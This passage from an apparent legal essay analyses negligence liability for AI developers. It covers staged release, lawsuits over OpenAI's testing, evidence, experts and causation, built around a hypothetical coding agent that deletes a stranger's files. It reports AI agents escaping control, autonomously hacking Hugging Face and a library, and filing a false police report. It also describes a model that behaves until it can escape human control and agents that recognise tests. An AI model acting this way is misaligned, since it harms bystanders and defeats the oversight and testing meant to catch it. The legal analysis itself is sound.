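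Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. If a misaligned model does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe as well as the harm. He concedes that this depends on how often near misses happen. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could use these damages to account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there were only ten, the deterrent would probably be too weak.

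### Delay, limited release or no release

In most cases, a developer can release a doubtful model in stages instead of releasing it to everyone or never releasing it. The developer starts with a few users, limited permissions or low-risk tasks, and allows more as evidence accumulates. Real use provides evidence that a test cannot, because the model is doing the work the developer wants to know about.

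The company could let its coding agent do 10,000 real jobs while keeping every deleted file for 30 days. If the agent wrongly deleted files in one job out of 1,000, it would do so about ten times, and the owners would get their files back. If nothing went wrong, the upper bound on the failure rate would be three in 10,000. The photographer's fault would probably not show up at this stage, since a one-in-50,000 failure has only about an 18% chance of occurring in 10,000 jobs. The company should therefore keep storing deleted files while it expands the release.

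Staged release works only if the company notices failures, can withdraw the agent, and starts where it can undo the harm. Otherwise it is experimenting on the first people affected. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot use stages in the same way, because it cannot recall the weights. Staged release also would not reliably catch the danger Weil describes, in which a model serves its users faithfully until it detects a chance to escape human control.

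Large companies can also limit their own use of a model. For Astra, OpenAI describes stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's full runs, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

Delay is most useful when the developer expects to learn something from it. Waiting a month for a more realistic test of a suspected fault may be reasonable, but waiting a month without studying the model would not make it safer. Holding the model back indefinitely is the right choice when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, and neither limits nor further research would reduce the risk enough. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026) shows that companies can withhold a model. It describes Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview, although the reason was the model's hacking ability, not doubt about its alignment tests.

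### The courts' reluctance to ban an activity

Judges may still hesitate to let juries decide that a company should not have released a product at all. The Restatement (Third) says that when a plaintiff claims that merely manufacturing a product was negligent, a court may consider the competing social concerns and decide that there was no duty. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that courts sometimes dismiss such claims because they doubt their own competence or defer to social norms or the other branches of government. This gives some support to Weil's prediction.

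A developer would need evidence to win such a ruling from a court that reasoned like the *Lance* majority. Wyeth argued that lawsuits would discourage new medicines, but it offered no figures and ignored the profits that patents protect. The court refused to narrow an existing duty on that basis and left the question to legislators. It noted that Congress, when it protected vaccine makers from some claims, also created a fund for injured people. A developer that warns of lost innovation should likewise have to show what the public would lose from a slower or more limited release.

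A company that has to pay damages may keep its model on the market, though large enough awards could have the same effect as a ban. Judges will probably be more comfortable with a claim that the company should have limited the release than with a claim that it should have cancelled it. The photographer can argue that the company should have kept deleted files for 30 days, without having to argue that it should have withheld the coding agent. Keeping the files would have cost little, and customers could still have used the agent from the first day.

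## How a court would judge whether the testing was adequate

If the photographer sues, the company will probably argue that it tested its agent properly. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a frontier developer's testing was adequate. The known cases have either settled or not progressed far, so ordinary civil procedure is the best guide to how the lawsuit would proceed from there.

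### Alleging bad testing without the test records

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states her version of the facts. If the defendant asks the judge to dismiss it, the judge assumes those facts are true and decides only whether they would make a valid claim. In federal court the facts must make the claim plausible, so the plaintiff cannot simply assert that the testing was inadequate. This is difficult for the photographer, who has to describe a failure of testing before she has a right to see any test records. She would have to start from the deleted folder, the server's logs and a system card that does not mention full disks.

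The family in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Ramakrishnan cites six other complaints over suicides or killings that contain similar allegations. In one of them, First County Bank alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o knowing that OpenAI had cut its testing short. The same lawyers filed several of these complaints, so the similar allegations don't corroborate one another. Neither the allegations nor OpenAI's answer that it tested thoroughly has been proven.

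A plaintiff's early victory may decide little, as it did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, including negligence. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In making these rulings, the judge assumed that the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard evidence about how the company had tested the chatbot.

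In another federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself is suing in California. First County Bank is suing in state court for his mother's estate. Judge Richard Seeborg ruled in the federal case in April 2026, less than four months after it began. A ruling at that stage can decide whether and where a claim goes forward, but it does not determine whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately.

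Most of the Californian cases are now in a single proceeding, JCCP 5431. According to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases in February, including *Raine*. The plaintiffs who requested coordination allege that OpenAI distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". OpenAI supported the request, while the Raine family and First County Bank opposed it. Judge Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, so until then nobody could challenge a complaint or ask the court to order the release of documents. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that late in the year the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

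### The suits by states and nonprofits

Public authorities and campaign groups brought the cases that deal most directly with agents, but none of the cases in this table is an ordinary negligence claim for damages.

| Plaintiff | Filed | What the plaintiff alleges about testing | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) | September 2026 | OpenAI's unsafe development practices led to the Hugging Face break-in | Seeks a court order |
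| Eight states, in separate suits | October 2026 | OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing | Consumer-protection statutes |
| California | November 2026 | OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Four nonprofits, against five developers | November 2026 | Developers have no reliable way to control their models | Unfair competition |

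Florida had sued OpenAI first, in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed in October. Their suits mainly concern harm to children and deception of adults, but they also object to what one state calls "cyberhacking agents", according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July break-in.

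Iowa's suit has a count on the testing of autonomous agents. Its attorney general had already alleged, in an August letter on behalf of several states, that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A negligence plaintiff could make the same allegation almost word for word.

But the states are suing under consumer-protection statutes (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*), and a deception claim depends largely on what a company told the public. A developer that tested reasonably might lose such a claim because it overstated its testing, while one that tested carelessly might win because it promised nothing. A victory for Iowa on this ground would therefore not show that OpenAI had fallen below the standard of care, although the evidence in the case might.

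California's suit comes closer to the question of care, since the state accuses OpenAI of unfair conduct as well as deception. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that a judge, not a jury, decides unfair-competition cases. If the case goes to trial, the judge can explain the decision, and that explanation could become the first detailed judicial assessment of a frontier developer's test environment. OpenAI says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

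California probably cares more about the court order than about the penalties, which are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. The state could argue for a much higher count based on misleading statements to the public.

LASST's suit shows why a bystander would struggle to bring a negligence claim on the same facts. The group says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to educating the public about the break-in (Ordonez and Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). Negligence law would almost certainly treat that harm as purely economic loss. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

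In the complaint drafted by Platkin LLP, the four nonprofits list incidents at several companies, including an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They argue that developers do not understand their systems well enough to protect the public at all. If the nonprofits are right, no testing programme now available would be adequate. Their case is therefore closer to Weil's argument about the decision to release a model than to the photographer's complaint about four days of work.

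### From chatbots to agents

Most of the suits for damages concern what a chatbot said to its own user. Encouraging a user to kill himself is also misaligned behaviour, since normally neither the user nor the developer wants it. The families' complaints about testing are therefore partly about alignment testing. A ruling in one of these suits on how much detail a plaintiff must give about omitted tests, or on which internal records a developer must hand over, would also help the photographer.

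Other issues would matter little. The developer could not blame the photographer for ignoring warnings or breaking its terms of use, because she never used the product. It would also struggle to argue that deleting a folder is protected speech. Because the logs record what the agent did, the court would not need to examine her state of mind, as it must when a chatbot has talked with a troubled person for months.

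The families have a large advantage over most victims of autonomous misconduct so far, because a death is undoubtedly physical harm. A court could hold in *Raine* that a developer must test how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers, and still dismiss a claim by a company whose only loss was the cost of investigating an intrusion.

### The records that would count

If a claim survives dismissal, it moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The lawyers who sought coordination in California expect discovery to involve terabytes of data. For the photographer, the most useful document is the test plan, because the company wrote it before having any reason to defend itself. She would compare the plan with the results for each version of the agent and look for tests the company skipped, postponed or narrowed. She should also ask the company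 to preserve the agent as released, including its weights, system prompt and tools, since an expert cannot rerun a test on a model that no longer exists.

A short testing period proves little by itself. The company could finish 30 runs of the disk-space test overnight, while a team could spend three months on tests that never involve deleting a file. In *Raine*, the fact that testing took a week matters less than what OpenAI had planned to do in the months it cut, and which parts of that work it dropped. The compressed schedule might be harmless if staff did the same work in parallel, but dropping tests of long conversations with distressed users would be strong evidence of breach.

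Staff objections vary in the same way. Suppose an engineer at the company the photographer is suing wrote to a manager that the agent deletes files it does not own, and that nobody had tested it with a full disk. That message identifies the danger and shows that the company knew about it. A message saying that the launch feels rushed would be much weaker evidence, because someone on a large safety team probably feels that way about most launches. A jury would also want to know how the manager replied. Even if the hearsay rule kept the engineer's message out as proof that the agent was dangerous, the photographer could usually offer it to show that the manager had notice of the concern.

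The plaintiff generally cannot use precautions the company took after the accident to prove that it was careless. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 and section 1151 of California's Evidence Code exclude them for that purpose, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. If the company added the disk-space test a week after the accident, she could mention it only for another reason, such as answering a claim that the test was impossible. The same rule covers the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic added after the accidents of July 2026, but it would not stop someone injured later from using them as evidence, because they would have been added before that injury.

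State authorities can obtain records before they sue. In August, Alabama subpoenaed all of OpenAI's potentially relevant documents, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Iowa and other states warned the company in a letter that courts could punish it for failing to preserve evidence, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

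California's case suggests how much this access can matter. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, a plaintiff who relied on published reports would have known about at most a third of them.

### Why independent experts are scarce

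Jurors will need expert witnesses to help them judge whether the test scenarios were realistic and whether a 0% failure rate was meaningful. Each side calls its own experts, and the judge first decides whether their methods are reliable enough for the jury to hear their opinions. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires experts to base their opinions on sufficient facts and to apply reliable methods to those facts. The judge may exclude an expert who says only that a careful developer would have done more testing. An expert who reruns the disk-space test on the released agent and reports that it deleted strangers' files in 4 of 30 runs is much more likely to be allowed to testify.

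Such experts are hard to find. Ramakrishnan cites figures showing that industry produced nearly three quarters of the notable foundation models of 2023, and that researchers have been leaving universities for companies. He points out that former employees of the leading laboratories founded many of the independent testing groups and still make up much of their staff. Some probably hold shares or options in their old employers, and many have friends there. The testing groups also depend on the laboratories for voluntary access to models, which they could lose by helping someone sue. Academics also have reason to stay on good terms with the industry, because it heavily influences the community on which the success of their research depends.

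These ties do not disqualify a witness. The other side can ask about shareholdings in front of the jury, and a former employee may be the person who best understands how a laboratory tests its models. The greater danger is that plaintiffs will find nobody willing to testify, while the developer can call on its own staff. A judge can appoint a neutral expert, but that expert would have to come from the same small field. Cost is also a barrier. If an expert charged $60,000 to examine the agent and testify, the photographer would spend more than twice the $25,000 her pictures were worth.

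Jurors can understand some failures with little expert help, such as a manager cancelling a planned test to save four days. They would still need a witness to explain what the test would probably have revealed, but that witness could be the engineer who designed the test.

### From the judge to the jury

Before trial, the company can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that no reasonable jury could find against it on the evidence. It would submit its test results and statements from its engineers. The photographer must then point to evidence of her own. The test plan, the cancelled test and an expert's reruns would almost certainly be enough to get her case to a jury. If she had only the deleted folder, and the company's engineers swore that they had tested the agent carefully, she could lose without a trial.

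At trial, the plaintiff must persuade the jury that the company was more likely than not careless. In California, nine of the twelve jurors are enough for a verdict. Jurors decide whether the company was negligent, usually without saying which test it should have run. A verdict for the plaintiff might frighten other developers, but they would not learn from it whether the fault lay in the skipped test, the system prompt or the decision to launch. It also would not bind another jury. Clear legal rules about testing are more likely to come from appeals, where judges explain why the evidence was or was not enough, but very few cases get that far.

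### When the accident itself is evidence

A plaintiff who cannot find out what went wrong may be able to use the accident itself as evidence of negligence. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse and hit a passer-by, who could not show what anyone inside had done. The court allowed his claim because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless. Lawyers call this rule res ipsa loquitur, "the thing speaks for itself".

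Under one traditional version of the rule, a court asks whether the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this helps little with AI models, because control does not distinguish accidents that suggest the developer was careless from those that do not. Under the Restatement (Third), the court instead asks whether accidents of this kind usually happen because someone in the defendant's position was careless.

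Whether a model's misconduct fits that description depends on how often careful developers have the same accident. In terms of odds,

odds of carelessness after the accident = odds before it × (accident rate if careless ÷ accident rate if careful)

Suppose that one developer in five skips the disk-space test, so the odds of carelessness start at 1 to 4. On the earlier figures, running the test and acting on it removes 81% of the risk, so skipping it makes an accident about 5.3 times as likely. After an accident, the odds become 5.3 to 4, or a 57% chance that the developer was careless. Now suppose that the best available test removes only 40% of the risk. Skipping it makes an accident only 1.7 times as likely, and the chance of carelessness after an accident is about 29%. An accident is therefore good evidence of carelessness only when good tests exist. This is a problem for plaintiffs, because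 the faults that tests miss are often the hardest to prove in other ways.

OpenAI has said that every major AI laboratory has found the same challenge. If careful laboratories also lose control of their agents, an escape is weak evidence that a particular laboratory was careless. But escapes across the industry could also mean that no laboratory was careful enough. A court could not tell which was true by counting escapes, so it would have to look at what each company had done to prevent them.

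### The behavioural malfunction proposal

Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a more specific rule for AI. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, the plaintiff should be able to take her case to the jury without further evidence of breach. He reasons that such a malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

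He offers two definitions of a malfunction and would let courts use either or both. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a human agent might and its conduct would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did the same. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation that its user or third parties hold. The photographer could probably satisfy both, since a technician who knowingly wiped a stranger's archive to make room would be acting unlawfully, and customers of a shared server expect other customers' software not to interfere with their files. A patient who receives a wrong dose because the agent misread a chart would have to rely on the second definition, because an honest mistake is not usually a crime. A model that writes a poor business plan would meet neither definition.

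In products liability, many states already let a jury infer a defect when a product has plainly malfunctioned, even if the plaintiff cannot identify the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would bring a similar rule into negligence, where it could also cover accidents during testing or internal deployment, before the developer has sold anything.

The proposal has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form creates a permissive inference, which allows but does not require the jury to find the developer careless based on the malfunction alone. The stronger form reverses the burden of persuasion, so the jury must find a breach unless the developer proves that it was probably careful. The table shows who would win on breach and includes strict liability for comparison, although strict liability does not require a breach.

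| Rule | No evidence except the malfunction | Jury finds the evidence evenly balanced | Developer proves reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, with no inference | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Permissive inference | Either, as the jury decides | Developer | Developer |
| Reversed burden | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Developer |
| Strict liability | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |

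California's existing version of res ipsa loquitur falls between the weaker and stronger forms. Under section 646 of its Evidence Code, a developer that offered no evidence of care would lose on breach. If it offered enough evidence to support a finding that it had been careful, the jury could still infer negligence but would not have to, and the plaintiff would keep the burden of persuasion. The photographer would therefore already have most of what Ramakrishnan proposes if a court accepted that a model's misconduct is the kind of accident that usually results from carelessness.

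### How close this comes to strict liability

The main objection is that either form would move negligence towards strict liability. The two would still differ in principle. The agent described earlier clearly malfunctioned when it changed patients' doses after reading a combination of notes that no available test could have found. Its developer would pay under strict liability, but could win under either form of the proposal by showing that it had tested well and released the agent with suitable limits. In practice, jurors who have just heard about an injured patient may not be persuaded by test records, and a developer that expects this will settle. The risk is greater with the reversed burden, because a developer would lose whenever the jury could not decide, and researchers' disagreements about alignment tests will often leave jurors undecided.

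Ramakrishnan concedes that his proposal would give up some of what he values in negligence. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has a reason to look for a company's test records and internal arguments, and publicity can deter companies more than damages do. He cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped bring about car recalls. If a malfunction is enough to get a case to the jury, some plaintiffs will stop looking for those records and arguments.

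He replies that it seems wrong to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation mainly for the public's benefit, and that plaintiffs will often investigate anyway because evidence of shocking conduct increases punitive damages. The allegations about GPT-4o's testing illustrate this. The argument about punitive damages works for a family suing over a death, but it is less convincing for the photographer, whose claim is too small to pay for much investigation. Without a malfunction rule, though, she might not sue at all, and then no evidence would become public.

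The permissive inference is easier to justify as a general rule, because it helps people who cannot obtain an expert and still lets a jury side with a careful developer. The case for reversing the burden is stronger when only the developer could explain what happened and it fails to do so. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had hurt him. The court let him rely on res ipsa loquitur and called on the doctors and nurses to explain their conduct. A developer that cannot produce its own agent's test results deserves less sympathy than the doctors and nurses did, because it could have kept those results.

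## Whether more testing would have prevented the injury

A jury that finds the company careless must still decide whether its carelessness caused the photographer's loss. Under section 26 of the Restatement (Third), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Causation*, conduct is a cause of harm when the harm "would not have occurred absent the conduct". The relevant conduct here is the company's failure to run the test, rather than its release of the agent. The jury cannot learn from the server's logs what would have happened if the company had run the test. The agent might have passed, or the company might have seen it fail and released it anyway. Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that scholars of AI liability have largely avoided causation because it is so difficult.

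### A worthwhile test that would probably not have helped

In the earlier example, a model had a 0.2% chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The omitted test would have detected the fault half the time, the developer would have fixed 80% of the faults it detected, and the test was worth about $6 million. A developer that skipped it to save $3 million in running costs was therefore negligent under the Hand formula.

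Suppose the loss occurs. The chance that the test would have prevented it is 50% × 80%, or 40%, so the loss would probably have happened even with the test. The plaintiff has to show that skipping the test more likely than not caused her loss, so she recovers nothing. Every later victim of a developer that skipped the same test would lose for the same reason.

| What the developer pays after a loss | Amount | Expected liability from skipping the test |
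|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the plaintiff cannot prove causation | $0 | $0 |
| Damages in proportion to the 40% chance | $4 billion | $8 million |
| Full damages for any breach | $10 billion | $20 million |

Running the test would cost the developer $5 million, including $2 million in expected false alarms. Under the ordinary rule, the developer saves that money by skipping the test, even though the standard of care requires it. Under either proportional or full damages, running the test is cheaper if the developer can pay the damages. Proportional damages match the harm caused by skipping the test, while full damages also cover losses that would have occurred even with the test.

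The ordinary rule can also make a developer pay too much. If a test would have prevented 60% of losses, a developer that skipped it pays for all of them. Overpayments and underpayments may roughly cancel out across many kinds of accident, but not in a field where most tests miss most faults, because developers there would usually pay nothing.

The photographer is in a better position. On the earlier figures, the disk-space test would have saved her pictures 81% of the time.

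A plaintiff can also rely on every test the developer carelessly skipped. Two tests that each catch half of all faults, and fail for unrelated reasons, together catch 75%. With the same 80% response, they would have prevented 60% of losses. A developer that skipped both would therefore be liable, but one that skipped only the second might not be.

A developer might try to lower the figure by testifying that it would have ignored a bad result. The House of Lords dealt with a similar excuse in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor had failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties, and said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The court held that the family could still prove causation by showing that any careful doctor would have used the tube, but they failed to show it. An American court that took this approach would ask what a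 careful developer would have done with the result.

### Zuchowicz and the case for leniency

Weil argues that the causation requirement will often defeat negligence claims against AI developers. In Ramakrishnan's version, a model gives advice that physically injures somebody, and the victim proves that the developer should have tested the model more. She must also prove that more testing would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard. She may be unable to, because nobody can trace the harmful advice through the model's inner workings. Weil concludes that developers should be strictly liable, since the victim would then have to prove only that the model injured her.

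Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would shut out a whole category of people with plausible claims. One example is the heeding presumption. A person injured by a product without a proper warning can rarely prove that she would have read and followed one, so some courts presume that she would have.

A court could similarly presume that a developer would have acted on a failed test. That would raise the 80% in the example to 100%, but the test would still have caught only half of all faults. The chance that it would have prevented the loss would be exactly 50%, and the plaintiff must show a chance above 50%.

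*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) is more helpful. In February 1989 Patricia Zuchowicz filled a prescription at a naval hospital in Connecticut, with mistaken instructions to take 1,600 milligrams a day of the drug Danocrine, twice the recommended maximum. Doctors diagnosed a rare and fatal lung disease that October, and she died in 1991. The government admitted negligence but disputed causation. Her husband had to show that the drug had caused the disease and that the excessive dose was to blame, since prescribing a normal dose would not have been negligent. He could offer no statistics because so few people had ever taken that much Danocrine.

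Judge Guido Calabresi, writing for a federal appeals court, upheld an award of about $1 million. He reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, the court may infer that the negligence caused it. The defendant then has to produce evidence that it did not. He traced the rule to *Martin v. Herzog*, the case of the unlit buggy, where evidence of a full moon or bright street lights might have shown that the missing lights made no difference.

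This reasoning fits a skipped alignment test well, because skipping a test is careless precisely when it makes a dangerous fault more likely to reach the public. But the case is a limited precedent. Calabresi was applying Connecticut law after a trial without a jury, and a lung specialist had testified that the timing of the illness suggested the overdose caused it. Abraham (2013) calls the decision the most "salient and provocative" of its kind, and warns that judges often must rely on intuition alone to decide which cases belong in this group.

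The inference also helps plaintiffs most when nobody knows how good the omitted test was. A developer that can prove the test would have caught only half of all faults has the rebuttal evidence Calabresi invited. Without such a measurement, the developer has nothing to offer in reply, and the plaintiff can win.

Ramakrishnan also quotes the commentary on section 28 of the Restatement (Third), according to which many courts are "lenient about the plaintiff's proof of causation" when the defendant's wrongdoing is clear, especially if the plaintiff has gathered all the evidence she reasonably could. Under section 28, the plaintiff still ordinarily bears the burden of proof.

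In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in the absence of one. Nobody saw what happened. California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A developer that skips a test likewise deprives the victim of the result she needs to prove causation.

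### Valentine and the test nobody ran

A later California case is much less favourable to plaintiffs. Mildred Valentine received silicone breast implants in 1975, and around 1976 doctors diagnosed her with the autoimmune disease lupus. She sued the manufacturer for injuries she blamed on the implants, although experts at both trials testified that her lupus symptoms had begun before she received them. One jury rejected her claim that the manufacturer was strictly liable for failing to warn. A second found no negligence in design or manufacture, but voted nine to three that the manufacturer had tested the implants carelessly. She also needed nine votes on causation, and only eight jurors thought the careless testing had caused her injury.

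In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, Reardon (1999) held for a state appeals court that the failure-to-test claim failed as a matter of law. Manufacturers test products to improve the design, correct the manufacture or warn users. Juries had cleared the manufacturer on design, manufacture and warnings, so a failure to test could not have injured anyone. Valentine argued that long-term studies would have revealed dangers then unknown to science. Reardon answered that it would be "beyond the pale" to impose liability based on the "unknown outcome of testing that was not done".

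The holding is narrower than this language suggests and doesn't necessarily defeat the photographer's claim. Valentine wanted liability for inadequate testing even without a fault in the implants or their warnings, and more than 30 controlled studies had found no significant link between implants and diseases like hers. The photographer can prove that a fault in the agent destroyed her pictures. She should therefore claim that the company carelessly released an agent that deletes other people's files, and use the skipped test to show why the company should have known about the fault.

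Later courts have followed *Valentine*. Bexis (2010), a defence lawyer who blogs about drug and device litigation, keeps a list of decisions rejecting a separate duty to test. It includes *Oxford v. Foster Wheeler* (2009), where a California court set aside a verdict for careless testing because the jury had found no design defect. In *Phillippi v. Stryker* (2010), a federal judge called the link between an injury and a hypothetical test "entirely speculative". Because the list includes only rejections, it does not show how often plaintiffs succeed by presenting poor testing as part of another claim. In one listed case, *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a Massachusetts court upheld a verdict for the plaintiff and treated poor testing as relevant evidence of a defect.

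The California Supreme Court was similarly cautious in August 2026. Patients said an HIV drug had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth, and that its maker had delayed a safer one. They conceded the drug they took was not defective. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Groban (2026) ruled for the majority that the company owed them no duty to release the safer drug sooner. Whether the delay would cause harm depended on clinical trials that nobody had yet run, and then on decisions by regulators and doctors. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter clinical trials are approved.

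A developer will cite *Gilead* against any claim based on a missing test, but the chain of events in the photographer's case is much shorter than in *Gilead*. The test would have taken four days, and the company alone would have decided what to do about the result. Groban also expressed substantial doubt that a manufacturer can be negligent when its product has no defect, but left the question open. Relying on that doubt will be awkward for a developer that calls its model a service, not a product.

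### Paying for a lost chance

Some American courts award damages for a lost chance, mainly in medical cases. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late cancer diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, but the Supreme Court of Washington let the claim go ahead. In states that accept the idea, the patient's family typically recovers a share of full damages equal to the lost chance.

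Applying this to the $10 billion loss gives the $4 billion in the table. The result seems fair when nobody can find out whether the test would have worked. But a court would make developers pay for more harm than they caused if it awarded a share of damages when the chance that testing would have prevented the injury was below 50%, and full damages when it was above. To be consistent, it would have to award the photographer only 81% of the $25,000, or $20,250.

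Courts may also hesitate to extend the rule beyond medicine. A patient goes to a doctor to improve her chances, whereas the photographer had no dealings with the company. California's appeals courts have rejected lost-chance damages even for patients, and the House of Lords did the same in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). But judges sometimes reach a more generous result without announcing a new rule. Ramakrishnan describes *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The court awarded full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have found him alive.

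### Running the omitted test after the accident

A developer can keep an exact copy of a frontier model's weights. If it has also kept the system prompt and tools, an expert can run the omitted test on the agent that caused the injury. The outcome of the test is then known, which removes much of Reardon's objection. Implants and drugs do not offer this kind of evidence. Nobody could go back to 1975, for example, and give Valentine's implants a long-term trial.

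Suppose the agent deletes a stranger's files in 4 of 30 runs. At that rate, a planned test of 22 runs would have had a 96% chance of catching the fault. If the company had a 90% chance of fixing the fault once found, the test would have had about an 86% chance of saving the pictures. Thirty runs give only a rough estimate, and the true failure rate could plausibly be as low as 4%. At that rate, the test would have had a 59% chance of catching the fault and a 53% chance of saving the pictures. Another 270 runs at $50 each would cost $13,500 and make the estimate much more precise.

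Rerunning the test can also solve the problem of the 40% chance. A test that catches half of all faults may catch some kinds nearly every time and others almost never. If the rerun catches the fault that caused the $10 billion loss, the chance that the test would have prevented the loss rises from 40% to about 80%, and the plaintiff wins. If the rerun misses the fault, the developer wins. If half of all faults fall into each group, a developer that skips the test faces an expected liability of $10 million, which makes the $5 million test worth running.

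The rerun has to reproduce the test the company would have run at the time. An expert who knows how the accident happened can easily design a scenario that makes it happen again. The photographer's case avoids this problem because the company had already written its test. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives a related warning that, when estimating risk after an accident, a failure can reveal what developers should have known, even though they did not know the model would fail in that particular way.

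The expert also needs the version of the model that the company would have tested, which may differ from the one it released. Websites and other outside systems may have changed too, so the expert may have to simulate them. A rerun of the test also depends heavily on records that only the developer holds. Kierans and colleagues warn that secrecy about testing makes it hard to establish liability after an accident.

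Evaluation awareness matters less when the skipped test is run after the injury than when a test is run before release. If the agent recognises the test and behaves well, the result overstates how safe the agent is, but it still shows what the developer would have seen at the time. The developer could use that result to show that running the test would have made no difference.

Rerunning a test cannot establish what the company's managers would have done about a failure. The best evidence is how they responded to earlier failures, or a written rule linking test results to release. An expert can at least test the likely fix on the preserved model. A developer's claim that it would have fixed a fault also needs testing, because an added instruction did not stop every attack in the replay of the Mythos 5 incident.

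### When somebody misuses the model

A third party's deliberate crime can be a superseding cause, meaning that it breaks the chain of causation between a developer's carelessness and an injury. But Ramakrishnan cites section 449 of the older Restatement (Second), under which a crime does not relieve the defendant of liability if its likelihood was one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was negligent. If a developer skips a test of whether users can get its agent to attack other people's servers, and a user then does so, the user's crime should not excuse the developer.

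The victim must still prove but-for causation, and misuse makes that harder. A hacker might have used a rival's model or written the attack himself. In the earlier variation, the web designer who told the agent to delete the photographer's folder out of a grudge might have been able to delete it by hand.

Even if the man who ordered the deletion needed the agent to carry it out, the photographer would have to show that the fix for the disk-space fault would also have prevented this deletion. If the company had responded to a failed test by locking the agent out of other customers' folders, the agent could not have carried out the man's instruction. If the company had only trained the agent to ask before deleting anything, he would have said yes and the deletion would have gone ahead.

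## How liability changes what laboratories test, record and publish

Suppose the company pays the photographer and starts work on its next coding agent. This time its engineers want to run the disk-space test and twenty new ones. The company's lawyer has a good reason to support them, because thorough testing would help persuade a jury that the company was careful. But the lawyer also has a reason to oppose any test whose results would be hard to act on. If the agent failed such a test and the company released it anyway, a later jury could conclude that the company knew of the danger.

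### The lawyer's case for testing

Under negligence law, a company's top lawyer can tell management that meeting or exceeding best practice makes it less likely to lose a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan points out that the lawyer could not make this argument under strict liability, where the company pays however well it tested. He expects lawyers and compliance staff would then have less influence, leaving more decisions to businesspeople and programmers who may worry less about such risks.

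Good test records can be worth money to a company even if the tests find nothing and prevent nothing. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing a $50 million accident, and good records would cut the company's chance of losing the resulting lawsuit from 70% to 30%. Before release, the records would then reduce the company's expected liability by $1 million.

### Knowledge and punitive damages

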